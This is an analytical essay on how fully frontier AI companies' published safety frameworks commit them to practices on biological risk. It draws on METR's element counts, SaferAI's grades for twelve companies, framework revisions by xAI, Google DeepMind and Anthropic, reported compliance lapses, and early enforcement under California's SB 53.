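Fuller reports would show outsiders how a company tested a model, but not whether it then did what its safety framework required. A company can ignore a good framework, and one that follows its framework can still put the public at risk if its thresholds are too high or its safeguards don't work. Published assessments mostly judge the text of the frameworks. Evidence about whether companies follow them is less complete, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. None of these assessments measures whether following a framework makes a biological attack less likely.

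### What twelve frameworks contain

The simplest way to assess the frameworks is to count the elements they contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in each of twelve companies' frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that have it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
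| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |

The three companies without capability thresholds are Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. METR lists every company except Cohere as covering biological weapons or a broader category that includes them. The figure of seven for drawing out a model's full ability may be the most worrying, because a threshold is of little use if the test understates what the model can do.

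A count can't show how good each element is. All twelve companies have something on accountability, for example, but that could mean a board committee that can reverse a decision or a vague intention to consult experts.

### SaferAI's grades

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked at how fully and firmly each framework commits the company to particular practices, though not at whether those practices are well designed. Working at SaferAI, they graded the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally towards the total:

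- **Identification:** how the company finds and describes the ways its models could cause harm
- **Analysis:** how much risk it will accept, and how its thresholds relate to that limit
- **Treatment:** its security, safeguards and monitoring
- **Governance:** who makes decisions and who checks them

Each criterion gets one of seven scores, from 0% if the company doesn't mention the subject to 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Within each group, the researchers weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be.

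| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
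| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

Scores were low partly because the standard was high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and other industries took decades to develop the practices behind it. But companies could improve a good deal by borrowing from each other. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, compared with the median of 18%. In governance it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. In analysis it would score only 39%, which is consistent with how hard it is to set a limit on biological risk when nobody has the necessary measurements.

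No company says what probability of a given harm it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it earned only 10% on this criterion because it gives no probability. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Nine companies scored zero on searching for kinds of risk they have not already listed.

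Independent checks were also rare. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. METR's later arrangement with Anthropic, which allows redactions but no veto, is a partial promise of this kind.

### Whether biological thresholds are stated as numbers

One criterion is whether a company expresses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities as numbers. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on it. The biology thresholds that METR quotes help explain why. G42 would act if a model enabled "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon, but doesn't say how many such people would have to succeed or on what test. OpenAI's threshold gives the year of its baseline, 2021, but no amount of uplift. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds because it thinks they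 "offer important flexibility" while the science is still developing.

A good score on this criterion doesn't necessarily mean that a company has a measurable threshold for biology. Stelling and colleagues single out OpenAI for giving some numbers, but their example concerns AI research. OpenAI would act if a model enabled a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Companies do set numerical thresholds for biology, but they put them in documents other than their frameworks. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls a score on the Virology Capabilities Test notable if it is at least 22.1%, the experts' average. For two longer virology tasks, the threshold is 80%. Opus 4.8 scored 47% on the test, and 77% and 89% on the tasks. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, so they would give no credit for these thresholds.

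Adding such marks to a framework would probably earn a company a better grade, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. Leading models scored above 22.1% long ago, so a threshold at that level would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from its predecessors. A useful threshold would be one that current models have not reached, based on what people can do with a model's help. The EU's code of practice already calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

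Even a precise threshold is hard to check if the test is private. Anterola and colleagues complained in July 2026 that companies often rely on internal tests, so outsiders cannot verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### What companies changed when they revised their frameworks

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and both frameworks became less specific. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also dropped the capability thresholds in the February draft. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

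Google DeepMind's changes affected biology directly. Its earlier threshold referred to particular kinds of help, such as help with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The September 2025 version refers to "uplift in reference scenarios", which is much less informative to outsiders. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its model's risk with that of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. They acknowledge that a company can simplify its public text without changing what it does, but outsiders have no way of knowing whether its practices have changed.

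When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said it had found thresholds fixed in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and used biology as its example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so those tests no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The policy therefore no longer specifies in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

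This is a good argument against basing the decision on one test, but a weaker one for leaving all test results out of the policy. Anthropic could have listed results that would oblige it to investigate further but would not count as proof of danger, much as it already does in its system cards.

Anthropic stopped promising to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable mainly because of competition, not because tests were ambiguous. GovAI reports a further reason, which is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes a promise to delay if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors with a "highly capable" model. But it defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to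 automate AI research, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not count.

Critics were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped the promise. Williams and Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding.

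The promise had never been unconditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but that it was easy to get the impression that it had bound itself not to.

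Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. They would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it would break, and they value the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest commitments it could easily have added, such as a minimum budget for safety work or a board vote before it releases very capable models.

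On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described the revision as minor. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which it applied that standard.

A year later, on 26 May, Anthropic replaced its upper biology threshold, having conceded in the system card for Opus 4.7 that many models literally met it. It used the new wording two days later in the card for Opus 4.8. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks companies' terms, says Anthropic presents the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision.

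The new wording probably did not change the decision on Opus 4.8, because Anthropic judged that model weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already placed below the threshold. But revising a standard days before applying it invites suspicion, even when the revision is sensible. A company could avoid much of that suspicion by applying both the old and new wording to its next model and publishing both results.

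Some of Anthropic's revisions have strengthened outside checks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes a marked-up comparison with most new versions of its framework, so outsiders can at least see what has changed.

### Promises kept and broken

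The companies that most plainly broke their promises are those that never published a framework. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve have published frameworks for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not published one when METR compiled the list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices. Graders can score only published frameworks, so companies without one avoid the kind of low marks that Cohere and Naver received for theirs.

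xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, as Stelling and colleagues point out. For a reader interested in biology, a missing card is worse than a poor one, because it leaves nothing to check.

Anthropic has reported several lapses of its own. In October 2024, after its first year with a policy, Anthropic said it had:

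- finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline
- replaced some of the tests of autonomy named in the policy without first amending the policy
- left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability in some evaluations
- failed, in one area, to design its tests to provide the safety margin it had promised

Anthropic said that all of these posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve the tests. It responded by doubling the interval to six months, which may have prevented rushed work but also made the promise easier to keep. Leaving out the techniques was potentially more serious, since it could have made a model look less capable than it was. Outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic chose to publish them, so a company that reports none hasn't necessarily behaved better.

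The best example of a company keeping a promise despite the drawbacks is in biology, where Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter safeguards that its policy required. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers for this purpose. One drawback was that the classifiers blocked requests from legitimate biologists, a problem Anthropic was still trying to reduce more than a year later.

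However, Anthropic describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable and says that the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible without cooperation from others. It kept its promise to implement the affordable safeguards, but before the promise that might have required it to stop came due, it withdrew that promise. One company's record can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that voluntary promises work best when keeping them doesn't threaten the business.

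Outside checks on compliance are narrow. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but this review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company wrote and approved a risk report on time without assessing whether its biology tests were any good. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with people, because it considered the model weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which tests to run, so this choice probably didn't break it, even if it was unwise.

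Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public risk report has significant redactions. Crossing either biology threshold doesn't trigger one, although the trust could ask for it. METR's early 2026 reviews of Anthropic's work covered sabotage, automated research and the monitoring of AI agents inside the company. The closest equivalent in biology is *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which was limited to public evidence.

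### Enforcement so far

Breaking some of these promises could be an offence under the law, but regulators are only starting to use it. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and twelve co-authors, described California as still at the beginning of implementing SB 53. The state had yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold, but that conclusion concerned the definition of an incident and did not settle whether OpenAI had followed its framework. In Europe, the AI Office's requests for information in August could lead to a finding against a company.

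According to Stelling and colleagues, it is also unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's law. The discretionary language that lowers a company's grade may protect it in court, since a policy such as "we may test models as appropriate" is hard to violate.

The law may not cover the document that researchers grade. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework that it published in December 2025. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. A regulator would probably enforce the compliance document instead, so a company could break a promise that earned it a good grade without breaking the law.

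### How much the grades are worth

The study's greatest weakness is that a company can earn marks for stating good intentions. xAI tied for the highest score, 75%, on commitments to disclose risks to the public, even though the researchers cite it as an example of a company that failed to publish promised results. Amazon got the highest score for security, 74%, for nearly three pages of detail that included the names of its encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues could judge only that description, not the security itself, which may well be excellent. They accept that they may overrate companies that write well but behave badly, and underrate those that do more than they publish.

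They grade only frameworks because system cards vary a lot, even within one company, and may describe something the company did once and has since stopped doing. That reason is sensible, but the choice affects the ranking. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in their grading (21% against 20%), while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

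The scoring also involves judgement. Four researchers took part and published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can challenge a particular one. But the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one across that line would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

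Weighting the four groups equally matters more. If governance were left out, OpenAI would come first with about 33%, ahead of Anthropic with 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. A framework written with help from the graders' own organisation is likely to address what they look for, even if they didn't favour it.

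The broad findings are more reliable than the ranking. No plausible change to the weights would turn a median of 18% into a good result, and anyone who reads the companies' biology thresholds can see that they lack numbers. The individual grades are also going out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which still included the promise to pause. Under the same criteria, the current policy would probably lose marks for dropping that promise and might gain some for its provisions on outside review.
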